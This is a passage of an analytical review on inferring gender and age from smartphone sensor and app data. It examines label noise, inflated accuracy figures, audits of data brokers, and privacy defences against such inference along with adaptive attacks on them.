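*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, by Lam and Stork, examines how many imperfectly labelled test cases are needed to match one perfectly labelled case, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. In the example above it is about 2.1, so testing on roughly 38,000 customers with contract labels would measure accuracy as precisely as testing on 18,000 with verified labels. An operator can find that many customers in its records in minutes, but it would also need to know the share of wrong labels, which would require asking at least some customers who really uses the phone.

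The calculation also assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, which is doubtful for phone contracts. If fathers often hold their daughters' contracts and the training labels contain the same error, the model may learn to classify the daughters' calling patterns as male. The test would then count those wrong predictions as correct. With 85% true accuracy and 10% wrong labels, the measured accuracy could range from 75%, if all the wrong labels belong to people the model classified correctly, to 95%, if they all belong to people it misclassified.

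This dependence can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Label errors that are independent of the model's mistakes shrink the differences between models (a five-point lead becomes four points in the example) but don't change their expected ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that image-recognition models could rank differently on the original labels than on corrected ones, especially where label errors were common.

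Software can search for label errors and remove them. To test such software, *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) added false labels to training data, used each program to remove the labels it flagged, and retrained the model on the rest. It then measured accuracy on unaltered test data. With phone data, the test labels may themselves come from contracts and be wrong, so researchers would need a verified sample like the one from SyriaTel.

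### Averaging several windows

A person who holds a phone for a minute produces many windows, and a model can combine its predictions from them. Suppose a model is right about 70% of windows, its errors are independent, and the majority of five windows decides. The decision is correct if at least three of the five predictions are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

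Accuracy rises from 70% to about 84% without any change to the model. With enough windows it would approach 100%.

In practice, the windows come from one person and share that person's peculiarities. If a man takes short, quick steps, the model may classify all of his windows as a woman's. If a model classifies every window correctly for 70% of people and incorrectly for the other 30%, voting across each person's windows leaves its accuracy at 70%.

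A model that averages scores instead of counting votes has the same problem. Let s² be the variance of the error in one window's score, and r the correlation between the errors in two windows from the same person. The errors in n windows add up to a total with variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The table shows how much of the original variance remains:

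| Correlation r | 2 windows | 5 windows | 100 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 50.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 80.2% |

Averaging more windows never reduces the variance below rs², the part of the error shared by all of a person's windows. Davarci and colleagues, for example, used taps in a balloon game to tell children from adults. Their classifier was right 85.3% of the time from one tap and 92.5% of the time from 30 taps combined. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote over 30 taps would almost never have been wrong.

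Gharib and colleagues tested averaging in A-GE with a minimum age of 16. The system averaged the probabilities from two windows, so a hesitant wrong answer of 0.45 and a clear right answer of 0.70 would give 0.575, which is on the correct side of 0.5. This should help because A-GE's wrong answers tended to be hesitant. They were only about 0.05 from the dividing line on average, and its correct answers were further away. The percentages match these counts out of 146 people:

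| Windows used | Accuracy | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One of 3 seconds | 83.6% | 122 |
| One of 6 seconds | 87.7% | 128 |
| Two of 3 seconds, averaged | 91.1% | 133 |

Averaging two short windows gave correct predictions for only five more people than using one window of the same total length. This may be because a jolt that spoils one short window leaves the other intact, but affects every feature of a long one.

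Gharib and colleagues call the two windows independent, although both come from the same person. If the scores followed a bell curve, two independent windows would raise accuracy from 83.6% to about 92%, and two windows with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 87%. The observed accuracy of 91.1% is closer to the figure for independent windows. However, the two predicted accuracies differ by only about seven people, so we can't tell from this test how much of A-GE's error comes from the person.

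Their other results support averaging less strongly. When they searched for the best settings at each minimum age from 14 to 21, a single window of five to nine seconds worked best at four of the eight ages and an average of several windows at the other four.

### Hazan and Shabtai's gender prediction

Hazan and Shabtai (2015), in *Noise Reduction of Mobile Sensors Data in the Prediction of Demographic Attributes*, applied noise reduction to predicting gender. They used installed apps, the amount of network traffic and accelerometer readings, data they assumed posed little risk to the user. According to their abstract, several simple rules of thumb for preparing the data and reducing noise improved accuracy. The abstract doesn't describe these rules or give accuracy figures.

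Press accounts give some figures but don't describe the heuristics either. The Jerusalem Post reported an accuracy of up to 92%. Jewish Business News' *New BGU*, about work at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, gives 80%, "improving over time to 92%". Neither account gives the number of participants. Both also omit the share of men among them, which is needed to compare 92% with always guessing the larger class, and the accuracy without noise reduction, which is needed to tell how much the heuristics contributed.

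Averaging would make accuracy increase over time. If a model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over three independent observations would be right about 90% of the time, and over five about 94%. But the accounts do not explain the increase, and it could have another cause, such as the model learning from more users.

Press accounts say the software's clues included how often the phone was upside down in a trouser pocket and the categories, number and size of installed apps. The Jerusalem Post reported that men tended to download more apps, larger apps and more paid apps than women. Seneviratne and colleagues also found that men tended to download more paid apps, but the number and total price of apps did not help their predictions.

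### When one model's noise is another's signal

Whether something counts as noise depends on what the model predicts. A child's taps on a parent's phone are noise for a model that estimates the owner's age, but they are good evidence that the owner has a child. Software that measures movement often subtracts gravity from the accelerometer readings. But gravity shows which way up the phone is, which Hazan and Shabtai used to predict gender.

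Cleaning data for a harmless purpose can also make an unwanted inference more accurate. To measure walking, a fitness app would discard the hours when the phone lies on a desk, correct for the phone's orientation and keep the stretches of steady walking. A company that wanted to predict gender would do much the same. In the 2019 gait challenge, correcting for orientation seems to have brought most of the improvement.

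A-GE is an example of this overlap because the readings it uses to check age also give clues to gender. Gharib and colleagues did not test whether gender is harder to predict from the windows that A-GE rejects, so it is unknown how much the quality checks help with predicting gender. They probably help somewhat, since a phone on a desk carries no information about its owner's age or gender.

Clean labels for some users can also be used to predict the attributes of others. Al-Zuabi and colleagues verified 18,000 users so that the operator could predict the age and gender of its other customers for marketing campaigns.

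A company could try to filter out the information it doesn't need, but that information often lies in the same part of the signal as the information it does need. The moving average described above would remove most of the difference between men and women at 9 to 12 hertz while leaving enough of the signal to count steps. But it would also leave the time between steps, which is a clue to gender.

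## How far the reported accuracies hold outside the studies

An accuracy figure describes how one model did on one test. The same method can score 20 percentage points lower on the same recordings if the researchers split them differently into training and test data, so ranking papers by accuracy would partly rank them by how easy their tests were.

In *One Small Step for a Man*, Riaz, Vögele and colleagues (2015) measured how the split between training and test data affects accuracy. They recorded 26 adults walking with sensors on four parts of the body, then predicted gender and age band (under 40, 40 to 49, and 50 or over) from a single step. In one test they divided the steps at random, so the same people appeared in the training and test data. In the other they trained on 25 people and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each person.

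| Sensor | Gender, people mixed | Gender, people kept apart | Age, people mixed | Age, people kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 92.6% | 85.5% | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Lower back | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 72.0% |
| Right wrist | 87.2% | 78.9% | 83.5% | 62.0% |
| Left ankle | 90.0% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 64.0% |

For gender, the ankle sensor was more accurate than the wrist sensor in the first test but less accurate in the second. The steep fall in accuracy for age seems more likely to have happened because the model had been recognising individuals, and because leaving out one of the six people in their forties left too few to learn from, than because the age bands were uneven. Riaz and colleagues blame the bands, which held nine, six and eleven people, but they were equally uneven in both tests.

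The model predicted the ages of people outside its training data with a root mean square error of about 11.5 years. The participants' ages had a standard deviation of 12.7 years, so predicting the average age for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

Class sizes can also mislead. Al-Zuabi and colleagues predicted gender with 85.6% accuracy in Syria, and Malmi and Weber with 82.3% in the United States. However, 64% of the Syrian sample were men, while Malmi and Weber used equal classes. One correction is to compute how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the model closes:

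(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This gives (0.856 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 60% for the Syrian model and (0.823 − 0.50) / 0.50 ≈ 65% for the American one, which reverses their order. The correction still does not account for differences in country and type of data. Van hamme and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing earlier gait studies, which also differed in equipment and recording length, so they relied on the results of the 2019 gait challenge instead.

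Some of the highest scores come from studies of very few people. *Gender Classification Using Smartphone Sensors and Machine Learning Approaches* (Suffian, 2022) reports a balanced accuracy of 90.6% for gender from 14 people. *Gender recognition using motion data from multiple smart devices* (2020) reports 98.7% for 56 people using a phone and a smart band, and 93.7% with the phone alone.

Recording more steps from each person does little to make such figures reliable. Riaz and colleagues found that 99.1% of the steps in one walk received the same gender prediction, so what counts is roughly the number of people, n. If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

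√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is 8 percentage points in a study of 14 people and 4 points in a study of 56. Chance could therefore shift the reported accuracy by about 16 points in the smaller study and 8 in the larger one. Studies whose accuracy is high by chance are probably also easier to publish than those whose accuracy is low by chance.

### Jain and Kanhangad's 94%

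Jain and Kanhangad's results for inferring gender from walking are among the best obtained with ordinary phones. According to Ruhan and colleagues, Jain and Kanhangad recorded 109 people with two smartphones and reached 94.44% accuracy for fast walking and 91.07% for normal walking. In the 2019 challenge, the best teams reached about 76%, and the weakest of the ten teams reached no more than 50%.

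The difference in accuracy may arise because Jain and Kanhangad had the same walkers in their training and test data, whereas the challenge kept people apart. *A Deep Learning Approach on Gender and Age Recognition*, by Sun, Lo and Lo, describes Jain and Kanhangad's study but doesn't mention how it split the data. Differences in the participants and recordings could also be responsible. The study's 109 people were two separate groups of 46 and 63, mostly aged 19 to 36. The challenge included children, and about half of its test recordings came from sensors in a backpack, facing an undisclosed direction.

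Sun and colleagues' results suggest how much these differences could matter. They used data from 640 people in the Osaka collection, which also supplied the challenge's training data, but with the sensor always on the lower back. They trained on 70% of the people, tested on the rest and repeated this ten times. Gender accuracy averaged 82.8% across all ages. With models trained and tested separately on each age group, it was 88.6% for adults and 73.9% for under-20s.

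A model can therefore come within three points of Jain and Kanhangad's result for normal walking without having seen the test walkers. Their accuracy may be higher than in the challenge mostly because they tested only adults, with a sensor in a known position. Mostafa, Elsagheer and Gomaa, in *BioDeep*, cite an earlier study by the same pair in which a similar method, using different features, was only 77.45% accurate on 42 people.

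Sun and colleagues' 82.8% also casts doubt on Ruhan and colleagues' 94%, since both come from the same collection. Ruhan and colleagues used longer windows and added sensors at the sides of the waist, which may explain some of the gap. Overlap between training and test data could explain the rest.

### Base rates

Even a reliable accuracy figure does not tell a company how often to believe a prediction. Suppose an age check is right for 90% of minors and 90% of adults, and a service uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 500 are minors:

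| | Flagged as a minor | Passed as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| 500 minors | 450 | 50 |
| 9,500 adults | 950 | 8,550 |
| *Total* | *1,400* | *8,600* |

The check flags 450 minors and 950 adults, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are adults. If s is the share of minors it flags, f the share of adults it flags and b the share of minors among users, then

P(minor, given a flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

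If 5% of users are minors, the share of flagged users who are minors is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32%. If half of 10,000 users were minors, the same check would flag 4,500 minors and 500 adults, so 90% of the flagged users would be minors. Balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases.

The service would have to cut false alarms from 10% of adults to 4.7% for half of its flags to be correct while still catching 450 minors. The false alarms may also affect some groups more than others. In A-GE's small test, a quarter of the older female participants were wrongly flagged. At that rate, 4,750 women alone would produce nearly 1,200 false flags.

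### Other countries, phones and years

A company that builds or buys a model will usually apply it to people unlike the original volunteers. *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (Khwaja, Vaid and colleagues, 2019) tested how well models work when those people live in another country. The models predicted personality, so the evidence for age or gender is indirect.

Participants in the United Kingdom, Spain, Colombia, Peru and Chile filled in a personality questionnaire and ran an Android app for three weeks. It recorded location, noise, light, movement, calls and how often they unlocked the phone. The researchers divided people at the median for each of five traits, so guessing would be right about half the time. They then compared models trained without any data from the test country with models whose training data included it:

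| Trait | Test country left out | Test country included |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 71% | 74% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 70% |
| Conscientiousness | 68% | 71% |
| Neuroticism | 72% | 72% |
| Openness | 70% | 69% |

The first three differences were statistically significant. A loss of at most seven points is fairly encouraging for reusing such a model, but this was an easy test. Four of the five countries are Spanish-speaking, so the training data for the Peru model still included Chile and Colombia. All participants were under 45, and most were 26 to 34.

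The absolute scores are harder to trust. When Khwaja and colleagues used only the 54 women's data, accuracy rose to between 74% and 87% with the test country included in training. Models usually get worse with less data, and choosing from 284 features with so few people can easily produce scores that are too high. The rise may also be due to personality showing differently in men's and women's phone use.

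The phones themselves also limited who ended up in the study's results. The researchers could use only 166 of the 545 people who finished, because too much data was missing for the others. Some had declined to share location, sound or calls. Only 53% of the phones had a step counter, and most of the gaps in acceleration and unlocking data came from particular models and manufacturers. If those were mainly cheap phones, the final sample would underrepresent people with low incomes.

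A classifier may also learn to recognise a phone model instead of its owner's gender, if women in a study own that model more often than men do and its accelerometer has a characteristic error. It would then fail when people bought new phones. Safi, Reyes and Egelman, in *Inference of User Demographics and Habits from Seemingly Benign Smartphone Sensors*, raised this possibility after collecting a week of data from 100 people, but left it for further work. They also suggested that men and women carry their phones differently when walking, for example in a pocket or a handbag. The accuracy of a classifier that relied on this difference would depend on local fashion.

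Mostafa and colleagues moved neural networks between four collections of walking data recorded with different equipment. They call this cross-testing, but they trained each network further on labelled examples from the new collection before testing it there. Reusing the networks made training 20 to 30 times faster, but the results don't show that a company could use a finished model on a new population without collecting new labels.

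Accuracy can differ even within one country. *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice* (Matthew, Miller and Tucker, 2024) examines how Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" according to the content they engaged with. Relative to the population, Facebook profiled more users as African-American in former slave states. Matthew and colleagues attribute this to Black users being easier to identify there, because their engagement with cultural content differed more clearly from that of other users.

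The same problem arises over time, especially with apps. In the invented example of Marta, deleting one photo-messaging app moved her from the younger class to the older. If young people switched to an app that was missing from the training data, the model would misclassify many of them as older. Walking should change more slowly, since it depends on the body. But Ruhan and colleagues (2025) list as a limitation that all their walkers came from one region and ethnicity.

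### Audits of data brokers

Companies already sell inferred attributes, and researchers can check them. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) examined 19 data brokers. The brokers' profiles came from web browsing, which they tracked with cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. The audit therefore covers the trade in inferred attributes but provides little evidence about inferences from motion sensors or app lists.

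In two of their three studies, Neumann and colleagues matched brokers' profiles to members of a survey panel. One study checked age and gender, and the other checked interests. In both, they calculated what share of the people a broker placed in a group really belonged to it. This is the same kind of figure as the 32% in the age-check example, so it needs comparing with the group's share of the population:

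| Broker's label | Average share correct | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

On these figures, an advertiser looking for men aged 25 to 54 would have done slightly better by choosing people at random than by using brokers' labels. Brokers' accuracy for that group ranged from 12.3% to 42.4%. Shared computers explain part of the error. The label "male" was right for 37.2% of people in households with children and 51.4% in households without.

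The conclusion that brokers did worse than chance may be too harsh. For most brokers, Neumann and colleagues could check only men aged 25 to 44, because the brokers' age brackets didn't match. By the population shares in the table, these men make up about 18% of internet users, so the brokers' 24.4% accuracy would be modestly better than chance. Likewise, if the survey panel had more women than men, the right baseline for "male" would be below 50%.

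The results were much better when advertising platforms could choose both the profiles and the websites. In early 2016 the researchers asked six platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of views came from this group, ranging from 40% to 72%. Some of this success may have come from choosing websites that such men visit, which requires no profiles.

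*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) later examined how brokers' profiling varies with socio-economic status, using five field tests and 15 brokers. According to a summary by Sapiezynski (2024), a co-author, people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

Companies may also have better sources than brokers. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker studied advertising aimed at people who make IT decisions. Demographic data that a company had collected itself, or information about the page where the ad appeared, worked better than both brokers' lists and random selection.

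Participants rated 48.8% of the statements made by Radway and colleagues' app, Priva-See, as accurate. The researchers compare this with the brokers' 24.4% figure to argue that their app makes more accurate inferences than the existing advertising industry. But the tasks were different, because the brokers' figure is for one fixed group that contains about a quarter of the population, while Priva-See selected what to infer about each person.

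The same broker audit could support the opposite conclusion, because brokers were right 87.4% of the time about an interest in sports, far above Priva-See's 48.8%. But most people are interested in sports anyway. A fair test would have Priva-See and the brokers predict the same attributes for the same people. Priva-See may well be more accurate, since calendars and photos contain a lot of information that brokers lack, but comparing 48.8% with 24.4% doesn't show that.

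### What the labels stand for

Nearly all the studies record gender as one of two values, so models trained on their data will always misclassify non-binary people. These errors don't affect the reported accuracy if the test data include no non-binary people, and they barely lower it if the data include a few. For example, if 1% of users are non-binary and a model correctly classifies 85% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 84.15%.

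For transgender people, the prediction may depend on the kind of data. A model based on walking responds partly to height and hip shape, while a model based on apps responds to interests and habits. The walking model could classify a trans woman as male while the app model classifies her as female. Whether the walking model is wrong depends on whether its label means sex or gender, which is unclear in studies that use the words interchangeably. Models could also misclassify other people who differ from the average of their group, such as women with long strides or men who like apps that are popular with women.

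Age bands can make age inference look more useful than it is. Sun and colleagues distinguished "teens" from adults with 86.6% accuracy, but they counted everyone under 20 as a teen, and their data included children as young as two. Telling a six-year-old from a 50-year-old counts as much toward that score as telling a 19-year-old from a 21-year-old. Riaz and colleagues chose their bands partly to keep the groups similar in size, which is sensible with 26 people, but those bands group a 20-year-old with a 39-year-old and separate a 39-year-old from a 41-year-old.

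Self-reported labels can be wrong too, since people may lie about their age or income. Accuracy also depends on how broadly researchers define a label. Neumann and colleagues counted people as interested in sports if they played, followed or attended any sport, or wanted to read about it. With a stricter definition, the brokers' 87.4% accuracy would have been lower.

### Profit and harm at low accuracy

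An advertiser doesn't need to be right about any particular person. Suppose showing an advertisement costs c per thousand views, the data cost another d, and targeting raises the share of views that reach the right group from b to a. Reaching a thousand of the right people costs c/b without the data and (c + d)/a with them. The data are worth buying if

d < c(a/b − 1)

Neumann and colleagues found that brokers' data raised the share of ad views that reached people aged 35 to 44 by 77%, although most of the labels were wrong. At that rate, the data are worth up to $3.85 per thousand views if those views cost $5, and up to $23.10 if they cost $30. They therefore concluded that brokers' data were often not worth buying except for expensive advertising.

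A wrong guess costs the advertiser half a cent at the lower price, but it can do the person much more harm. An adult whom an age check wrongly flags may lose access to a service. A false inference about income could be serious for someone whose eligibility for public benefits depends on such data.

Correct guesses can also do harm, even when most guesses are wrong. The age check in the example produced a list of 1,400 people, of whom 32% were minors, compared with 5% of all users. The list would therefore be a great help to someone who wanted to find children. Average accuracy also understates the risk to people whose data are unusually revealing, such as the half of Malmi and Weber's users whose gender the model predicted with 97% accuracy.

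## Ways to block the inference and their limits

A fitness app needs to detect whether its user is walking, but not the user's gender. If the phone altered the sensor readings before passing them to the app, the app might still recognise walking but no longer be able to infer gender. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Protecting Sensory Data against Sensitive Inferences*. They wanted users to decide what an app may infer from a sensor, not only whether it can access the sensor.

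For a window of readings S, they look for the transformation G that makes this difference as small as possible:

P(gender inferred from G(S)) − P(activity recognised from G(S))

With two classes, the aim is for the gender classifier to be right half the time, not never. A classifier that is always wrong gives the gender away to anyone who reverses its answers. The loss for one window therefore has one term for gender and one for activity:

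L = |0.5 − g| − ln a

Here g is the probability that a classifier gives to "male", and a is the probability it gives to the actual activity. Three invented versions of the same window show the trade-off:

| Version of the window | g | a | Gender term | Activity term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Slightly altered | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Replaced by noise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

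Replacing a window of sensor data with noise hides gender perfectly but makes the data useless, so altering the window slightly is best. Later systems often multiply the privacy term in their objective by a weight λ, which sets how much activity-recognition accuracy to give up for privacy.

Some conflicts remain whatever weighting is used. In the data Malekzadeh and colleagues used, a height threshold of 172 cm predicts gender correctly more than 80% of the time. A transformation that preserved information about the user's height would therefore often reveal their gender too.

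### Random noise and differential privacy

The simplest transformation adds random numbers to the readings. Differential privacy puts a limit on what anyone can learn from the result. In its local form, which applies to data leaving a single phone, a randomising procedure M must satisfy this condition for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set of outputs O:

P(M(x) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in O)

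A small ε means strong privacy. If men and women are equally common, no one can infer gender from one protected window with accuracy above e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

The same limit applies to telling walking from jogging, so Yang and Ardakanian (2025) object in *CLOAK* that differential privacy suppresses wanted and unwanted information alike. They add that its main purpose is to hide whether a particular person is in a dataset, but here the attacker already has that person's readings.

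The guarantee also weakens with each window, because the values of ε add up. After 50 windows with ε = 0.1 each, the total is 5 and the ceiling is 99.3%. The user's gender is the same in every window, so an attacker can average out the noise added to each one.

### Transformations trained against a classifier

Malekzadeh and colleagues instead let a neural network learn what to change:

1. They train a classifier on raw data to recognise both activity and gender.
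2. They freeze the classifier and put an autoencoder in front of it. This is a network that compresses a window and rebuilds it at the same size.
3. They train the autoencoder to reduce the loss, so that the classifier still recognises the activity in the rebuilt window but is undecided about gender.

They tested the method on two datasets of people walking, jogging and going up and down stairs. MotionSense came from 24 people with an iPhone in a front pocket, and MobiAct came from 48 people with a Samsung phone loose in a pocket in any orientation.

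| Dataset and test | Activity, raw | Activity, altered | Gender, raw | Gender, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense, same people in training and test | 95.1% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 49.3% |
| MobiAct, same people in training and test | 94.3% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 49.8% |
| MotionSense, new people | 86.3% | 85.2% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
| MobiAct, new people | 70.5% | 65.0% | 66.2% | 45.5% |

Activity recognition fell by about three percentage points on average. But the sensor data revealed much less about gender to begin with when the classifier was tested on people outside its training data, which is closer to what an app would face with a new user. Two-thirds of the MobiAct participants were men, so the classifier could have matched its 66.2% score on new people, or come close, by always answering "male".

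Research on these defences usually assumes that the company running the server provides the service properly but may also try to infer sensitive attributes from the data it receives. *DYSAN* (2020), another system that transforms motion data, calls this an honest-but-curious server.

### Separating activity from personal attributes

An autoencoder trained to hide gender has to be retrained if the user wants to hide age instead. Gn, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *CFD-HAR* by splitting the compressed version of each window into two parts, one for the activity and one for personal attributes. The user gives each attribute a weight between 0 and 1, and the system rebuilds the window without the attributes the user wants to hide.

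Gn and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of height, weight, age and gender. They measured how well a classifier recognised the activity and how well it identified the person from the predicted attributes:

| Hidden attributes | Activity score | Identity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Height | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Weight | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.24 |
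| All four | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The identity score doesn't show whether each attribute was well hidden. It fell from 0.79 to 0.24 when only gender was hidden, although height, weight and age should still have distinguished most people in a small group. Perhaps the system removed more than the user asked for. Gn and colleagues acknowledge that the separation can be imperfect and that training usually requires people to disclose the attributes they may want to hide.

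Yang and Ardakanian's system, also called CLOAK, learns which information to keep rather than which to remove. It compares windows of the same activity from different people and learns an embedding in which they are similar, so the embedding tends to leave out personal information. A diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic data step by step, then generates a new window from this embedding. A separate classifier steers the result away from the user's actual gender.

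Separating the private attribute from the activity seems to help keep the activity recognisable. *PrivDiffuser* (2024) compared an earlier system from the same pair, also called PrivDiffuser, with a method that steered away from the private attribute without first separating it from the activity. Activity recognition was 97.0% accurate with PrivDiffuser and 94.9% accurate with the other method.

### PATN and real-time protection

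Most of these systems need a complete window of readings before they can alter it. With 128 readings at 50 a second, the first window takes 2.56 seconds to fill, which is too slow for a game that responds to tilting. *Privacy on the Fly* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called PATN that avoids this wait. It uses the last 15 seconds of readings to predict the small changes needed for the next five seconds, then adds them to the readings as they arrive.

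PATN uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, and takes 0.36 milliseconds to produce the changes. It can alter a reading by at most 5% of the standard deviation or the average on that axis, whichever is smaller. The change also must not exceed the natural variation the researchers measured while people used a phone fixed to a table.

The training loss has three terms:

L = L_mislead + 0.3 × L_shift + 0.3 × L_size

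The first term is small when the gender or age classifier gives the opposite of its original answer. The second term applies the same test to many overlapping windows and averages the two worst results, which covers an app that starts its window at an unexpected moment. The last term keeps the changes small.

Song and colleagues tested PATN against classifiers that predict gender, using data from the 24 people in MotionSense, and against classifiers that predict whether the user is a child or an adult, using data from 1,875 people playing five phone games. They report an "attack success rate", which is the share of the classifier's originally correct predictions that PATN makes wrong. They also report the equal error rate, which is the classifier's error rate when its cut-off is set so that it misclassifies the same share of both classes, for example 20% of men and 20% of women. A perfect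 classifier has an equal error rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Gender: success rate | Gender: equal error rate | Gender: AUC | Child or adult: success rate | Child or adult: equal error rate | Child or adult: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 8.3% | 0.979 | – | 7.6% | 0.972 |
| Differential privacy | 14.4% | 17.5% | 0.931 | 4.1% | 12.0% | 0.952 |
| Changes computed from past readings, without prediction | 24.0% | 25.9% | 0.772 | 13.0% | 19.1% | 0.889 |
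| PATN | 40.1% | 41.7% | 0.662 | 45.0% | 46.2% | 0.549 |

PATN did much better than the alternatives, but the comparison is unfair to differential privacy. All the methods had the same tight limit on the size of the changes, which probably allows too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Song and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as near random. That is reasonable for age, but the AUC of 0.662 for gender is slightly higher than the one Malmi and Weber obtained when inferring income from app use.

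The altered readings remained useful. A step counter found 7,937 steps in them, compared with 7,916 in the raw data and 8,683 in PrivDiffuser's version. The equal error rate for recognising activities rose only from 5.1% to 6.6%.

### Leakage from behavioural embeddings

Some apps check who is using a phone by how that person types, swipes or walks. A model turns the behaviour into an embedding, and the app compares it with one stored earlier. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (August 2026), Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues examined whether such embeddings also reveal gender, age and height. They tested 11 models on nine datasets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the embeddings and reported the best result.

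Gender was easiest to infer from voice, with two models reaching 86.1% and 94.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 56.9% to 77.8% for eye movements, 50.2% to 70.4% for walking, and 61.3% to 69.1% for typing and touch. Khan and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, which makes some of them look more revealing than they are. For example, about 60% of the participants in the typing dataset that produced the 69.1% were men, so the baseline there should be closer to 60%.

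They then tried four ways to remove gender from finished embeddings:

- **IVE** deletes the directions in the embedding that are most closely associated with the attribute.
- **HSIC** reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute.
- **PASS** makes the attribute harder to predict while trying to preserve how the embeddings are arranged relative to each other.
- **AED** rebuilds the embedding with a network trained against an attribute classifier.

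The table gives some of the results. The equal error rate here is how often the app gets a person's identity wrong when the cut-off is set so that it rejects the right person as often as it accepts the wrong one.

| Embedding | Method | Gender accuracy | Identity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice (ECAPA-TDNN) | AED | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.9% → 1.0% |
| Voice (WavLM) | AED | 94.8% → 57.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
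| Walking (FG-FCN) | HSIC | 70.4% → 53.5% | 5.6% → 5.5% |
| Eye movements (EKYT) | PASS | 77.8% → 69.9% | 8.8% → 8.8% |
| Typing (BehaveFormer) | IVE | 69.1% → 50.0% | 19.5% → 35.5% |
| Touch and motion (BehaveFormer) | IVE | 63.5% → 55.4% | 12.2% → 44.7% |
| Touch and motion (BehaveFormer) | AED | 63.5% → 53.4% | 12.2% → 13.0% |
| Touch (Type2Branch) | AED | 62.7% → 65.2% | 8.1% → 11.6% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that personal attributes are easy to remove from voice data, even though it reveals the most, but hard to remove from typing and touch data with any of the four methods. They trace the difference to the geometry of the embeddings. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. If one reflects gender and the other distinguishes individuals, a company can delete the first and still recognise its users. But if a single number reflects hand size, which varies both between individuals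 and between men and women, deleting it removes information about both gender and identity. Typing rhythm and touch pressure seem closer to this second case.

This explanation is plausible, but the resistance is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. AED removed most of the gender information from BehaveFormer's touch embeddings with little loss in performance, but it made gender easier to predict from Type2Branch's. Some of the tests were also very small. The percentages for the typing dataset are consistent with a total of 42 predictions, so a drop from 69.1% to 64.3% is a difference of only two predictions.

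### Attackers who adapt

A defence that fools one classifier may not fool another. A company that suspects its users of altering their data can apply the same protection to recordings from people whose gender it knows, then train a new classifier on the results. Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei (2020), in *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge*, tested this attack on their own system and on the Anonymizing Autoencoder from Malekzadeh's group.

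Their system compresses each window into an embedding z and moves it from one gender's average to the other's. For a woman walking, this gives:

z′ = z − (average for women walking) + (average for men walking)

The system then rebuilds a window from z′. The original classifier's accuracy for gender fell to 17.8%, which would be 82.2% for anyone who reversed its answers. Hajihassani and colleagues therefore also tried tossing a coin for each window to decide whether to make the switch. Yang and Ardakanian later ran the retraining attack on CLOAK with the same dataset, MotionSense:

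| Protection | Gender accuracy of a retrained attacker |
|---|---|
| Anonymizing Autoencoder | 93.7% |
| Switching gender in every window | 98.8% |
| Switching gender by coin toss | 77.2% |
| CLOAK, attacker with a convolutional network | 54.0% |
| CLOAK, attacker with a transformer | 57.0% |

Switching every window gives almost no protection, because the attacker only has to learn that the labels are reversed. Of these defences, only CLOAK withstood attack. Always answering "male" would be right about 58% of the time in this group, so neither attacker seems to have learned anything useful.

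The same 24 people supplied the training and test data in these experiments, so a retrained attacker might do worse on people it wasn't trained on. This makes CLOAK's result more impressive, although the result covers only one attribute in one small group.

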